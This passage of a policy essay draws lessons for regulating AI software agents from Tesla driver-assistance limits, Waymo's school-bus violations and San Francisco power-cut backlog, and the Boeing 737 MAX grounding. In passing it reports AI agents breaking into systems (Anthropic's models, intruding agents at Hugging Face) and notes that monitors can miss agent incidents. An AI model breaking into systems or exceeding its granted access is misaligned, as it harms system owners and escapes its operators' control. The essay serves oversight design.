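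A limit in an owner's manual is like a rule in an agent's prompt, because each works only if the driver or agent chooses to follow it. Under Regulation 157, the car itself checks the type of road. Tesla's cars already had maps and cameras, so a similar check was at least partly feasible. Carmakers selling driver assistance in countries that apply UN rules must meet a separate standard, Regulation 171. According to the text on EUR-Lex, it sets minimum requirements for Level 2 systems and bars them from reducing the driver's control.

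NHTSA also had trouble measuring the problem because Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. Incident data can therefore mislead even when nobody hides anything. A developer that counts only the AI agent incidents its monitors flag can miss others in the same way.

### Waymo's school buses and the San Francisco power cut

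Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American robotaxi service. Its cars have no driver who might misuse them, so any traffic violation comes from the driving system itself.

In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. No child was reported hurt. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles. But the district said some violations had happened after earlier fixes, and more followed the recall. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

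The district had asked Waymo to stop running during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, but Waymo refused. Texas law did not allow cities to regulate driverless cars, so local officials could not require it to stop. Pausing for a few hours a day would have removed most of the danger while engineers tested the repair, without shutting down the whole service. California's DMV can now impose this kind of restriction.

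On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

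A hypothetical example shows how quickly requests to remote staff can back up. Suppose ten staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, five requests arrive each minute and no queue forms. During a power cut, 25 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes in the road.

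Stopping to ask a person was cautious for any one car, but it became hazardous when much of the fleet did it at once. Software agents could create a similar backlog of requests. If a company's order ledger goes offline, every agent that depends on it may escalate in the same minute, leaving staff who review a few cases an hour with hundreds. An operator should test its escalation process with many simultaneous requests and decide in advance what agents may do if nobody answers.

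California's new rules deal with only part of this. A car waiting for remote help may be unable to leave a closed area within two minutes, and a company with a backlog may struggle to answer the fire service in 30 seconds. Companies must also report immobilised cars, which should at least show officials how often such stops occur. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions with less help.

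### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the clearest example of an order to stop a whole fleet. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused automatic flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Other countries grounded the aircraft first, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March, three days after the second crash.

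The order lasted 20 months, until the FAA let the aircraft return to service on 18 November 2020. Airlines first had to install new software that compared two sensors and could not push the nose down repeatedly. They also had to change some wiring, make a test flight with each stored aircraft, and give pilots new training, including time in a simulator. Anyone could check whether an airline had met these requirements. OpenAI had no comparable list of conditions when it restarted its hacking tests in July 2026.

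As with Cruise, the regulator did not have all the facts when the FAA approved the aircraft, partly on the basis of what Boeing told it. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines.

### Where software agents differ

A fleet of cars grows only as fast as a company can build or buy cars, which gives regulators time to learn from each stage. But a developer can start thousands of copies of an agent in minutes. If agents had to complete 50,000 hours of operation in place of California's test mileage, 1,000 copies could do it in 50 hours. Many harms take longer than that to surface, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models did. A staged permit for agents should therefore require a minimum period and a minimum amount of use at each stage, and cap the number of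 copies.

Driving is also a single task, and traffic law already sets out much of what a good driver does. A permit can specify streets, hours and a top speed because these largely determine the danger. For a general-purpose agent, the nearest equivalent would be a list of permitted actions. A regulator could first let an agent read files, then let it make reversible changes, and let it make payments or message strangers only after the earlier stages had gone well. But adding a tool would be more like switching to a new kind of vehicle than adding a street, so the regulator could infer less from one stage about how the agent would perform in the next.

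Finally, a car has a physical location. An official who closes a street knows which cars are in it, and police can trace a car to its owner through its number plate. An AI agent may run on servers in one country and attack a system in another, through accounts that belong to neither. Hugging Face could lock the intruding agents out of its own systems, but it could not order them to leave anyone else's, and at first it didn't know who was running them. An equivalent of California's two-minute order would require agents to carry an identity that outsiders can read, and their operators to answer an emergency line at any hour. These requirements would not help against an operator that hid its agents' identity or ignored the call.
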